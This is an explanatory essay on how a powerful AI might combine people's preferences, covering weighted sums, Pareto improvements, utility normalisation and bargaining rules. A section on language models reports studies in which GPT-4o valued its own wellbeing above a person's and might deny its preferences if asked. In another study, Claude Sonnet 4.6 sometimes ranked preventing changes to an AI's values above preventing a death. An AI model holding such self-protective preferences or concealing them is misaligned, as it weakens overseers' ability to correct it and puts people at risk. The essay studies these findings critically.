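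When there are many people, a shared good can make everyone better off even if each of them values it only slightly. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use either to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares almost nothing for other people's simulations. If each person decides alone, they all run simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousand times less valuable to them, which is a thousandfold gain.

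An AI that maximises a weighted sum would make the switch for them unless somebody had more than a thousandth of the total weight, which is a thousand times the average. If the weights add up to 1, a galaxy spent on the shared good adds 1 to the sum, and a galaxy spent on one person's simulations adds 1,000 times that person's weight. If one person has more than a thousandth of the weight, the AI fills all million galaxies with simulations of that person, and everyone else loses nearly everything.

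Forethought points out that people's values might diverge so far that no shared good exists. A good that everyone wants a little of might also be worthless or cruel by some other standard, but the people themselves would still endorse the outcome.

### Many decisions instead of one

If the AI makes many small decisions instead of one, people who lose from one may gain from the next. Suppose that in each decision the AI can either do nothing or act so that one person gains 3 points and the other loses 1, and that Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who gains. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the AI acts every time, because helping Alice raises the weighted sum by 1.4 and helping Bob raises it by 0.6.

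After the first decision, one of them is below the baseline. The probability that Bob is below it is about 5.5 per cent after ten decisions and less than one in a million after a hundred. Each of them can endorse having the AI make all the decisions without endorsing every one.

This works only if the AI keeps making some decisions in Bob's favour. If his weight falls below a quarter, the AI stops acting on the chances to help him, because Alice's weighted loss is now larger than his weighted gain. It still acts on the chances to help her, so Bob loses a point in about half of all decisions and never gains any.

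People can also lose repeatedly when the weights are equal. If each extra flight from an airport helps hundreds of travellers a little and disturbs the same village, the villagers will lose every time the AI considers adding one. Later decisions also can't make up for a loss if the first decision kills someone or determines all the others. Forethought warns that the most important choices about the future might come early and then persist, which would leave few later decisions to offset people's losses.

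### Preferences about other people

So far, Alice and Bob have cared only about what they get themselves. Suppose instead that each resents the other's success, so that each person's utility is their own units minus s times the other's. At the baseline both have a utility of 30 − 30s. An even split of the 100 units gives both 50 − 50s, which is better for both as long as s is below 1. When s equals 1, Alice's utility is the negative of Bob's, so nothing can benefit both, however much the AI creates. People who only want to be richer than their neighbours are in this position. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* likewise concedes that the desire for status limits how far growth can align people's goals, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

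Caring about others can also leave someone worse off than at the baseline. Suppose utility is linear again and the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, but Alice now values each of Bob's units at 0.4 of one of her own, while Bob still cares only about himself. Each unit that goes to Bob adds 0.4 to the weighted sum through his utility and 0.24 through hers, or 0.64 in total. A unit that goes to Alice adds only 0.6. The AI therefore gives Bob everything, which leaves Alice with a utility of 40. Her baseline utility was 42, so she doesn't endorse the result. If she hadn't cared about Bob, the AI would have given her all 100 units.

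### Whether any Pareto improvement exists

The existence result assumed that some available outcome is better than the baseline for everyone. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what a very powerful AI should aim at, argues that no such outcome exists when "everyone" means billions of people. He was responding to a proposal that an AI consider only Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence.

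His argument uses only two people, a fanatic and a heretic. The fanatic believes that anything as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics. He considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one determine the fate of the world, no matter what it gave him. The heretic strongly objects to punishment. If the AI punishes heretics, the heretic is worse off than at the baseline, and if it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off.

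Cederborg thinks that such a fanatic would be unusual, but that each part of his morality is common. Many people believe that someone who witnesses a serious crime must call the police, that bad people deserve punishment, and that it matters who is in charge. Among billions of people, somebody will hold all of these beliefs and refuse to compromise on them.

One participant in the discussion replied with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake. An AI can make up to twenty more cakes and can torture heretics without limit. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake for himself, wants the heretics to suffer, and dislikes every cake they get as much as he likes one of his own. The AI can still benefit everyone by giving the fanatic eleven cakes and each heretic one. The fanatic gains eleven points from his own cakes and loses nine over the heretics'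 cakes, for a net gain of two. The participant expected the real world to be like this, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

Trade is weak evidence for this. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, show that under a separability condition, people who care how others fare behave in competitive markets exactly as if they cared only about their own consumption. So a fanatic who hates his customers might buy and sell just like anyone else.

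A weighted sum also has trouble finding the outcome that benefits everyone in the cake example. Give each heretic a weight of 1 and vary the fanatic's:

- Below one half, all twenty cakes go to the heretics, and the fanatic loses twenty points.
- At exactly one half, every division of the cakes scores the same, including the one that benefits everyone.
- Between one half and 1, the fanatic gets all the cakes, and the heretics are no better off than before.
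- Above 1, the AI also tortures the heretics without limit.

Cederborg's main answer to the example was that cake wouldn't persuade his fanatic to accept the AI, because he objects to the AI itself. The other participant doubted that people would keep such values after reflection. The fanatic doesn't object to the baseline, where heretics also go unpunished, so perhaps he doesn't care about punishment for its own sake. Learning more might change his mind, or the AI might find a way around his objection, such as creating successors that are unable to punish anyone and so have no duty to do it. The participant estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that objections like this rule out every Pareto improvement.

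Cederborg replied that the fanatic's view is a value, not a belief about facts, so learning new facts needn't change it. Building a successor that can't punish would be another way of failing to punish. And reflection would have to change all fanatics, not just most of them.

The other participant eventually accepted that the argument works when the baseline is a world with no AI, so they suggested a baseline in which people build the AI and it does nothing. The fanatic couldn't then complain about the AI's existence, since it exists either way. Cederborg answered that a slightly different fanatic might think that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and so would prefer it to one that acts and leaves heretics unpunished.

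The next suggestion was to ignore any preference that other people be worse off. Cederborg answered with an example that involves no ill will. Two followers of ancient Egyptian religion disagree about a pile of stones that once formed an older temple and later a newer one. One thinks that any AI that can rebuild the older temple must do so, and the other thinks the same about the newer one. Each would consider an AI unethical if it did otherwise, and would rather have no AI than an unethical one. The AI could easily meet either demand, but not both.

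Cederborg describes such demands as hard constraints. If one person insists on something and another refuses it, no option will satisfy both, however many the AI has. But people who satisfy the expected-utility axioms can't be quite so absolute, because they will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a large enough chance of a better one. Suppose the fanatic gains 1 point over the baseline if the AI punishes the heretic and loses 9 if it doesn't. The heretic loses 9 if the AI punishes him and gains 1 if it makes him rich instead. The fanatic will accept only a lottery with more than a 90 per cent chance of punishment, and the heretic only one with less than a 10 per cent chance, so no lottery suits both. If the fanatic lost only 0.05 points when the heretic went unpunished, he would accept a 5 per cent chance of punishment, and both would endorse that lottery. A fanatic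 who condemns any AI that leaves punishment to chance would still refuse.

Cederborg is probably right about all of humanity, since his argument needs only one pair of people with incompatible demands among billions. A weighted-sum AI could still act despite such a pair. It would give the fanatic his small weight, overrule him, and leave him worse off by his own preferences than if nobody had built it. If its designers removed his preferences about heretics from his utility function, he would seem better off but still wouldn't endorse the result.

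Cederborg notes that economists do something similar when they call a policy a Pareto improvement without asking whether anyone wants heretics to burn. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* allows for such people more openly, by defining a good outcome as one where almost everyone is better off and almost no one is worse off. Cederborg's argument doesn't rule out such an outcome. But if a few people may lose, someone has to decide which losses are acceptable, and those few could include a heretic whom the AI punishes just as easily as a fanatic whose wishes it ignores.

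## Putting people on one scale and choosing their weights

The range of weights that Alice and Bob would both endorse depended on assuming that one point of utility means the same for each of them. Each person's unit is arbitrary, so even perfect knowledge of their preferences can't justify that assumption, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

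Choosing a scale for someone has the same effect as choosing their weight. For any positive k,

$$w_i\,u_i(x) = \frac{w_i}{k}\cdot\big(k\,u_i(x)\big)$$

so multiplying Bob's utilities by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying his weight by ten.

People compare the strength of each other's preferences all the time, for instance when a parent gives the last painkiller to the child who is in more pain. Harsanyi hoped to base such comparisons on what he called extended preferences, such as whether someone would rather live Alice's life with Alice's tastes or Bob's life with Bob's. This gives a single scale only if everyone has the same extended preferences, and *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that other writers have often disputed that they do.

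The alternative is normalisation, which calculates a common scale from each person's own utility function. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that we might have different reasons for doing this. We might believe that this scale measures how strong people's preferences really are. We might think that some people's preferences are stronger, but that letting them dominate would be unfair. Or we might think that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and just want a scale that everyone can accept.

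### Relative utilitarianism

Range normalisation gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

Relative utilitarianism adds up these normalised utilities with equal weights. It treats people equally in the sense that moving anyone from their worst option to their best counts the same. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* describes this equality in terms of chances. Raising Alice's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst by one percentage point exactly offsets lowering the same chance for Bob by one point.

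Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived the rule in *Relative Utilitarianism* by weakening the conditions of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's preferences satisfies all of a short list of plausible conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a choice between the available options not depend on what people think of other options. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part of this condition that stops the method from taking into account how strong people's preferences are.

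Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a kindergarten example to show why unavailable options might matter. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. Four of the five children prefer x. To see how little they gain from x over y, we have to consider unavailable options, such as ones where one of the four dies instead. On a scale from a child's own death to getting 1,001 toys, the extra toy is worth almost nothing.

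Peitler and Schlag prove that allowing this kind of context leads to relative utilitarianism. They assume that the planner obeys the expected-utility axioms, follows preferences that everyone shares, and ignores who holds which preferences. They then relax Arrow's conditions in two alternative ways. One version sets each person's 0 and 1 from the options now available, and the other sets them from every option possible in that setting. Both versions give everyone the same weight, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't do.

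The argument for equal weights starts with three people and three options. Each option is best for one person and worst for the other two, so the normalised utilities are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Swapping the people only swaps the names of the options, so the planner must be indifferent between all three. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities, which gives the options scores of w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the three weights must be equal. Peitler and Schlag extend this to other choices by assuming that adding or removing an option changes nothing if, for each person, some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good.

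The choice of scale can change which policy maximises the sum. In another of their examples, a monopolist can either charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists often measure the benefit to buyers by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Total surplus is $82,500 with the single price and $71,250 with separate prices. We can instead measure each group's surplus as a fraction of what it would get if the product were free. Moving from separate prices to the single price then lowers the students' figure from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism, which adds these fractions, favours separate prices. Adding up dollars favours the adults because they are willing to pay more.

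### Which options to count

Range normalisation depends heavily on which options are listed. In the cake example, it rescales each person's utilities to 0 for no cake, 0.67 for half and 1 for a whole cake, so splitting the cake has the highest total.

If we now add the option of sending Bob to prison, Bob gives it a utility of −270, and Alice gives it 0 because she gets no cake. Alice's normalised utilities stay the same, but Bob's become 0.9 for no cake, 0.97 for half and 1 for a whole cake. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 1.9, while splitting it scores 1.63. Bob loses his half because the options include a terrible outcome that nobody was going to choose for him.

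The AI could avoid this by normalising only over the options it has at the moment, but then its choices can form a cycle. When there are only two options, normalisation gives everyone who isn't indifferent the same difference in utility between the options, so the AI follows the majority. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Offered two options at a time, the AI will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every rule that normalises only over the current options can produce such a cycle.

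They prefer to normalise over all the choices that might come up, according to how likely each one was at the outset. This avoids the cycles and allows one decision to matter more to someone than another decision does. But it is much harder to carry out, because the AI needs a probability for every set of options it might ever face.

### Variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also object that range normalisation depends only on the extremes. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat each theory as a voter. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on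 the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so under it she should not lie.

The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Carl puts every option that involves a lie at 0 and every other option at 1. Other people use a scale that covers twenty billion lives, so saving a family of five is worth one four-billionth of the range. If a lie would save the family, more than four billion of these other people would have to favour it before their combined utilities outweighed Carl's.

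Variance normalisation looks at all of the options instead. It subtracts the average of a person's utilities and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how far the utilities typically are from that average:

$$\hat u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1N\sum_{x}\big(u_i(x)-\mu_i\big)^2$$

If most options differ only slightly on someone's scale, σ is small compared with the range, so those slight differences count for more than under range normalisation.

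The rule is meant to give everyone an "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure a person's influence by how far their utility function is from the nearest one that gives every option the same utility. With two options, a person whose utilities are −4 and 1 is five times as far from indifference as one whose utilities are 3 and 4. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives everyone equal influence.

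Other ways of measuring distance support other rules. Using only the largest difference gives range normalisation, while adding up the absolute differences gives a rule that equalises the average distance from a person's median option.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's other argument is about voting power. Suppose we don't know how much weight anyone will have, and we give one person a tiny amount more. Variance normalisation is the only rule under which this raises that person's expected normalised utility by the same amount, whoever they are. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, not how much the change matters, we get a rule that makes the average difference in utility between two options the same for everyone. They prefer variance normalisation because it is the only rule that both arguments support.

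### One man against eight billion

Thomas Cederborg, who gave the example of the fanatic and the heretic, argues that variance normalisation would be disastrous for an AI that adds up people's utilities. To support this, he describes a man who gives one option a utility of 1 and all the others 0.

If there are N options, the average of Bob's utilities is 1/N and their standard deviation is √(N−1)/N. After normalisation, the gap between his one good option and any other is

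$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}} \approx \sqrt N$$

An ordinary person who gives half of the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of one half, so dividing by it widens the gap between 1 and 0 to 2. If Bob gets his way, each such person loses at most 2, and eight billion of them lose at most 16 billion. Bob's preference outweighs all of theirs once √N is greater than 16 billion, or N is greater than about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

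An AI could easily have that many options, because 68 yes-or-no decisions produce more combinations. Cederborg imagines an AI choosing what kind of AI should replace it. Some designs give every person a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, and varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ designs. If the ordinary people's utilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, each can lose up to about 3.5, but this raises the threshold only to about 7.7 × 10²⁰.

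Cederborg says that the two related rules have the same problem. They turn out to have it with far fewer options.

| What the rule makes equal | Bob's gap with N options | An ordinary person's gap | Options Bob needs to outvote eight billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from worst to best option | 1 | 1 | he never does |
| Standard deviation | about √N | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average difference between two options | about N/2 | 2 | 32 billion |
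| Average distance from the median option | N | 2 | 16 billion |

Under range normalisation, two people who each lose as much as Bob gains outweigh him. But that rule would give Carl more influence over whether to lie than billions of other people.

The number of options also depends on how we count them. If we group all possible futures into 1,000 broad kinds and Bob accepts only one kind, his gap is about 32, so he outvotes only 15 ordinary people. More generally, if his favourite has probability p, his gap is 1/√(p(1−p)). Weighting options by the probability of facing them, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose, doesn't solve the problem, because Bob still has more influence when what he wants is less probable.

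Cederborg accepts that Bob's preferences are very unusual, but one such person among billions would be enough, and others might adopt preferences like his to gain influence. People with less extreme preferences also get extra weight. Someone who accepts only one option in a million has a gap of 1,000 and counts as much as 500 ordinary people. The same formula helps someone who would be happy with anything except one option in a million, because it would take more than 500 others to impose that option on them.

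Variance normalisation is more plausible for a person choosing between moral theories, because that person usually considers only a few actions. Moral theories also seldom favour an outcome because it is bad by another theory's standards, whereas Bob's one good option might be one in which everyone else suffers. For an AI with a vast number of options, Cederborg's objection seems decisive against using variance normalisation without some limit on each person's weight.

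### How much a wrong weight matters

Every normalisation rule can be disputed, so an AI will probably give some people more weight than a fair standard would. How much this changes a division of 100 units again depends on how fast returns diminish.

Suppose the fair weights are equal, and the AI gives Alice r times Bob's weight by mistake. Let the value of one more unit to someone who already has c units be proportional to 1/c^γ, so a larger γ means that returns diminish faster. The same calculation as in the earlier example then gives

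$$\frac{\text{Alice's units}}{\text{Bob's units}} = r^{1/\gamma}$$

| Utility of c units | γ | Alice's and Bob's units if r = 1.1 | Alice's and Bob's units if r = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/c | 2 | 51 and 49 | 76 and 24 |
| log c | 1 | 52 and 48 | 91 and 9 |
| √c | 0.5 | 55 and 45 | 99 and 1 |
| c | 0 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

When returns diminish, a 10 per cent error has a small effect. With logarithmic utility, Bob loses about 5 per cent of his units, and the fairly weighted total falls by as much as it would if about 0.1 per cent of all the units disappeared. With linear utility, the same error leaves him with none. A tenfold error puts Bob below his baseline of 30 units in every row.

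Choices between a few fixed options work differently. With the original cake, an error in Alice's favour has no effect until her weight passes two thirds, and then she gets the whole cake.

It also matters whether the errors in people's weights are independent. Suppose a decision sets 1,000 people against another 1,000 who have just as much at stake, and each person's weight is typically wrong by 50 per cent in a random direction. Each group's total weight will typically be wrong by less than 2 per cent. But if the AI sets the weight of everyone in one group 50 per cent too low, that group's total will also be 50 per cent too low, however many people are in it.

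Philosophers call someone a "utility monster" if their preferences are so strong that maximising the sum means serving them at everyone else's expense. If Alice gets ten times as much utility from every unit as Bob does, the AI treats her as if it had given her ten times his weight, so the last column of the table also describes this case. Her extra share isn't a mistake if the difference is real and we want the highest total, but Bob is still below his baseline and won't endorse the result.

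Range normalisation prevents this by giving everyone the same distance between their worst and best outcomes. But it does so even when someone really has more at stake, such as a person whose illness makes them capable of far worse pain than anyone else.

### People with no weight

If someone's weight is zero, the AI will accept any loss to them for the smallest gain to anyone with a positive weight. Owning something useful is enough for the AI to ruin their life, even if nobody dislikes them.

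Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, show that a reasonable-looking requirement can leave some people with no weight. They require that if two separate groups both consider x at least as good as y, the combined group must as well. Under some technical conditions, any rule that meets this requirement sorts people into ranked classes and takes a weighted average of the preferences in the highest class present. People in a lower class count when they are the only ones in the group, but they lose all weight as soon as one person from a higher class joins.

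A stricter requirement removes the classes. If one group strictly prefers x to y and another considers x at least as good as y, the combined group must strictly prefer x. Everyone then has a positive weight, and Alice's weight relative to Bob's stays the same whoever else joins. Dhillon (1995) shows in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* that a similar principle, together with anonymity and a weak independence condition, leads to relative utilitarianism.

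These results concern people who already have preferences. People not yet born have none for the AI to learn, so they can count only if people now alive care about them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, defends this limit. Her argument was about a scheme in which the AI finds a bargain between its users, but it applies just as well to a weighted sum. She thinks the users should be the people alive when the AI is launched. She argues that the AI can observe and reliably identify only people who exist, and that its builders need agreement only from them. If those people want future generations to do well, their utility functions already include that wish.

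Even weak concern could add up. If eight billion people with a weight of 1 each care about a future stranger one ten-billionth as much as about themselves, that stranger has an indirect weight of 0.8. But this weight applies to what the living want for the stranger, which may not be what the stranger will want. For example, parents might want their descendants to keep the family religion. If the living resent some future group, its indirect weight could be negative.

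Another participant in the discussion objected that not everyone wants future people treated well, and that treating them well might include giving them a say. Suppose 90 per cent of today's users would share power with future generations, and the other 10 per cent would agree only if they kept all of their own power. Repeating the process would concentrate power among those who refuse to share. For example, if those who share give half of their power to each new generation, and a tenth of every new generation also refuses to share, the refusers would hold more than half of all power after 12 generations.

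Kosoy replied that the AI would settle the matter once, so the original 10 per cent would keep only their 10 per cent. She thought this was acceptable in return for their agreement, and doubted that any alternative would have fewer problems. The other participant later withdrew most of the objection, reasoning that if a better arrangement existed, the parties to the first bargain should find it.

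The reply is convincing about whose agreement the builders need, but it doesn't show that future people would endorse the outcome. A child born the day after the launch would probably have existed without the AI too, so the child has a baseline and could end up below it, yet the child's utility has no weight in the sum. For people who exist only because of the AI, the baseline is unclear.

### Unequal weights in language models

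Current language models don't explicitly maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, but they may still value people unequally without anyone intending it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values in 23 models. They described two possible states of the world and asked the model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

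They then fitted a utility function to these choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. The function fitted the choices of more capable models better.

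To compare groups, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b for each country. This let them calculate how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one life in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

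These exchange rates aren't strictly weights, because the model was comparing lives rather than people's utilities. But an AI that used them to distribute medicine would treat people much as if it had misweighted their utilities by a factor of ten. The method can also exaggerate small differences. If two countries' curves both have a = 0.5, a gap of 1 in fitted utility corresponds to a ratio of more than seven lives to one.

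Mazeika and colleagues also tried to correct a model's values. They took profiles of citizens from US census data, had language models play these citizens in an assembly, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to match the assembly's preferences. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 41.7 to 79.6 per cent, and its political bias fell. Developers can therefore change a model's apparent values, but because the citizens were simulated, the experiment doesn't show that real people would endorse the new values.

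Later work has questioned what the exchange rates mean. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a neutral option, the model consistently valued lives in different countries equally. Without that option, it again valued them unequally. Much of the apparent bias may therefore come from how the model breaks ties. Tie-breaking would still matter if an AI had to choose which of two patients to treat, since it couldn't answer that it was neutral.

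Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but placed the questions inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the exchange rates were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. The order within a category changed most for human lives, where the outcomes were saving or extending a life in one of seven world regions.

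Some of the changes could affect safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. A developer who measured the model's weights in one setting could be badly wrong about its weights in another.

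It is also uncertain how much these utilities affect what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models also do better work for groups, countries and policies that they rate highly. It found no such effect across 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, even though the two sides' fitted utilities were usually far apart.

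## Bargaining rules that protect each person's baseline

A weighted sum ignores each person's baseline. Bargaining theory, the branch of economics about how people divide the gains from an agreement, starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. An AI could use the baseline as the disagreement point, rule out every outcome that leaves someone below it, and choose among the rest. Everyone can endorse the AI's choice as long as some outcome puts everyone above the baseline, though there may be no such outcome for the fanatic and the heretic.

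### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. With weights, the rule is:

$$\text{choose the } x \text{ that maximises } \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_i(x)-d_i\big)^{w_i}, \quad\text{with every } u_i(x)\ge d_i$$

Here d_i is person i's utility at the disagreement point, and the weights add up to 1. Nash's original rule gives everyone the same weight.

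Take the example in which Alice and Bob have 30 units each without the AI, 100 units with it, and linear utilities. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum gave Alice everything. The Nash rule maximises (a − 30)^0.6 × (70 − a)^0.4, where a is the number of units Alice gets. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.6}{a-30}=\frac{0.4}{70-a}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a=54$$

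Alice gets 54 units and Bob gets 46. The AI has added 40 units to the 60 they already had, and the rule divides those 40 in proportion to the weights, giving Alice 24 and Bob 16. If Bob's weight fell to 0.01, he would get 30.4 units and still endorse the result, because his baseline is 30. A badly chosen weight can take away most of his gain, but it can't put him below the baseline.

The rule also works without normalising people's utilities. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the AI makes the same choice. But for the same reason, the choice can't depend on who has more at stake. Suppose there is one painkiller for two children, and neither gets it if the talks fail. With equal weights, the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss, even if one child is in agony and the other has a mild headache.

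Treutlein lists a set of conditions that only the equal-weight Nash rule satisfies. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, and it must not depend on anyone's name or on the zero points and units of their utilities. Removing options that the rule didn't choose must not change the outcome. This last condition prevents the problem that range normalisation had with the option of sending Bob to prison. We can replace it with the requirement that if we fix what some people get and let the others bargain again over what remains, they reach the same result.

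### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The main alternative, from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, considers how well each person could possibly do. It puts everyone's disagreement point at 0 and their best possible outcome at 1, then chooses the Pareto-optimal outcome that gives everyone the same fraction:

$$\frac{u_i(x)-d_i}{u_i^{\max}-d_i}\quad\text{is the same for every person } i$$

Suppose Alice and Bob start with nothing and have 100 units to divide. Every unit they can use is worth the same to each of them, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The equal-weight Nash rule gives them 50 each, which is all Bob can use and half of what Alice can. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Alice about 67 and Bob about 33, which is two thirds of the most each person could use. Some people find this fairer, but it leaves Bob with less because he is easier to satisfy.

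Treutlein prefers the Nash rule, partly because it gives more to a goal when more people share it. In Treutlein's example, two of three people have identical utility functions, and there is one point of surplus to divide between their shared goal and the third person's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half a point to each goal, while the Nash rule gives two thirds of a point to the shared goal. Among eight billion people, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could therefore give one person's unusual goal as much as a goal that a billion people share, though it could also protect that person if a billion people hated them.

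### The weighted sum behind the product

If lotteries are available, the Nash outcome x* also maximises a weighted sum, with these weights:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{w_i}{u_i(x^*)-d_i}$$

A tiny rise in person i's utility raises the logarithm of the product by λ_i times that rise. If some other outcome had a higher sum of utilities weighted by λ_i than x*, the AI could increase the product by switching to that outcome with a very small probability. But x* has the largest product, so no such outcome exists.

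For the division into 54 and 46, both weights are 0.025. With equal weights, every division of the 100 units has the same weighted sum, so this division is only one of many that maximise it.

The weights also depend on the available options. With square-root utilities and 100 units, the Nash rule gives Alice about 54 units and Bob about 46, and Alice's weight in the matching sum is 0.52. With 60,000 units, Alice gets about 36,000 and Bob about 24,000, and her weight is 0.55. To reproduce the Nash outcome with a sum, designers would have to find that outcome first and then calculate the weights.

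Without lotteries, there may be no weighted sum that picks the same option as the Nash rule. In the earlier example, with options worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) and a baseline of (3, 3), no weights give the third option the highest sum. The Nash rule chooses it because each of the other two leaves someone below the baseline.

### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, arrives at the same rule by imagining someone who doesn't know which person they will be. A utilitarian in that position would maximise their average utility over all the people they could be, while an egalitarian would maximise the utility of the worst-off person. Calculating the average requires the probability of being each person and a common unit of utility. Identifying the worst-off person requires a common unit and a common zero point. Garrabrant thinks the common unit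 is the hardest of these to find.

A weighted geometric average raises each person's utility to the power of their weight and multiplies the results. If each person's utility is zero at their disagreement point, this is the weighted Nash product.

Garrabrant also shows that, for some choice of units, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree with the Nash rule. In the example, we divide Alice's gain by 24 and Bob's by 16, so that the division into 54 and 46 gives each a gain of 1. No division then has a weighted sum above 1, and every other division of the 100 units leaves one of them below 1. This agreement is appealing, but we found those units by solving the Nash problem, so it gives no separate reason to think that Alice's 24 units matter as much as Bob's 16.

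Another defender of geometric averaging claims that when trade-offs are linear, no linear weights would be acceptable to both parties. As in the 100-unit example, a sum of linear utilities never favours a compromise over both extremes. Geometric averaging divides the gains in proportion to the weights, so the parties have a range of weights to negotiate over. The defender therefore reads Harsanyi's theorem as proof that an AI that obeys the expected-utility axioms can't represent an agreement between people who joined voluntarily.

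That conclusion is too strong where returns diminish, since Alice and Bob could both endorse a range of linear weights when their utilities were square roots. But linear trade-offs are common, because people's chances of winning something indivisible always trade off linearly. If there is one hat, each percentage point added to Alice's chance of getting it lowers Bob's by exactly one.

### What happens to the axioms

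An AI that strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results breaks the independence axiom. Garrabrant accepts this and defends it with a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California. The following utilities, measured as gains over the disagreement point, fit the story:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
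| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| California | 3 | 30 | 90 |

If California isn't possible, the couple choose Boston. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob gets the job, and they have to decide in advance what to do if he doesn't. Falling back on Boston gives them expected gains of 3 and 25.2, with a product of about 76. Falling back on Atlanta gives them 3.2 and 24.4, with a product of about 78. They now prefer Atlanta, because Bob does very well from the chance of California. This violates the independence axiom, because adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their ranking.

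The usual objection is that someone could easily exploit such a couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they agreed on a policy before they knew about the job and still count Bob's good fortune in the possibilities that didn't happen.

One reader objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that both would do better if he promised to compensate Alice for moving there. Garrabrant had assumed that Bob couldn't compensate her for such a large sacrifice. Another reader suggested keeping the axiom by letting the value of each city depend on whether Bob got the job offer. But with only a 10 per cent chance of the job, the couple would still fall back on Boston, so their utility function would have to change with the odds as well.

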